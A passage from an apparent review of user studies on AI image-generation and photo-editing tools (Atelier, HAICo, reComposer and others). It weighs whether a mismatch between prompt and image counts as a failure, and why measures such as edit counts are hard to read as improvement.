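Twelve people with intermediate or professional experience of photo editing each worked on two photographs, one with the AI-chosen controls and one without them. Eleven preferred having the AI's controls and the twelfth had no preference, but participants felt significantly less in control with them (p = 0.046). In a direct comparison, six felt more in control without the AI's controls and three felt more in control with them. With 12 people and many ratings, a result so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence, but it fits what participants said. They could change any value the AI proposed, but often didn't know why it had proposed that control.

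People spent about 17 minutes on each photograph with or without the AI's controls, so the AI didn't save time. They changed settings by hand more often with the controls (26 times a minute) than without them (11 times), and on average accepted only 35% of the AI's proposals unchanged.

### Whether a mismatch is always a failure

In all of these studies except perhaps the first, some people found out what they wanted by looking at pictures. One user of Adaptive Prompt Elicitation hadn't thought about lighting until they saw some options in a question, and then "definitely had a preference". Another began with a 21-word request for a bedroom and finished with a 160-word prompt that included light strips under the furniture. If this user hadn't thought of light strips at the start, leaving them out of the first picture wasn't a mistake. Even if the generator had followed the 21 words exactly,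 the user would probably still have wanted changes. So some of what looks like correction is people making up their minds, and they would still need to do this with a generator that followed prompts more exactly.

A mismatch can improve on the intention. One of Atelier's users asked for grass in the background, got what looked like a Swedish lake, and said, "But now we're just in Sweden. I think that's great."

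Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, argue on these grounds that improving the match between prompt and picture solves the wrong problem for many people, because it assumes they already have a direction. Their system, HAICo, shows a grid of ideas before making any full-size picture, and later turns requests for changes into menus of options. Twenty-four people, mostly computer scientists with no design training, made posters with both HAICo and ChatGPT. Raters found the HAICo posters more novel (3.22 against 2.41 out of 5) but not significantly more useful. Four of the five raters had taken part in the study, though they didn't know which system had made each poster.

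For professionals with a fixed brief, though, a surprise is just more work. A designer who must use the company's fonts has no use for a better one found by accident, and GenTune's users had clients who wanted everything outside the requested change to stay identical. One of reComposer's graphic designers had an idea for a "very specific thing" but found it hard to put into words. Five of HAICo's users said ChatGPT was still useful when they had a clear vision, although one of them thought such cases were rare.

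Both sides can be right about the same picture, since a brief may fix the typeface and the character but leave the setting open. Even the people exploring ideas with HAICo complained when ChatGPT changed things they had meant to keep. Surprises are welcome only in details the person hasn't decided. reComposer's settings for each decision are meant to let the user mark which details are fixed and which are open.

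The disagreement also makes it hard to say what counts as improvement. The researchers present every row of this table as a benefit of the new tool:

| System | People | What the researchers counted | Ordinary method | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Prompt Elicitation | 128 | Rounds of generation needed | 8.06 | 4.88 |
| HAICo | 24 | Requests for changes per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| reComposer | 8 | Edits | 4.8 | 11.4 |
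| Atelier | 12 | Manual changes per minute | 10.98 | 26.15 |

People did less in the first two rows and more in the last two, but the counts alone don't show whether either change was an improvement. Fewer rounds may mean that the tool understood the person sooner, or that people settled for a result early. More edits may mean that editing finally had some effect, or that the tool kept getting things wrong.

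Satisfaction can't either, since people's goals may have shifted along the way. The researchers noticed the missing clay style only because the marketing manager had described it aloud before starting. A study could ask people to write down what they want beforehand, then ask them afterwards which departures were deliberate.
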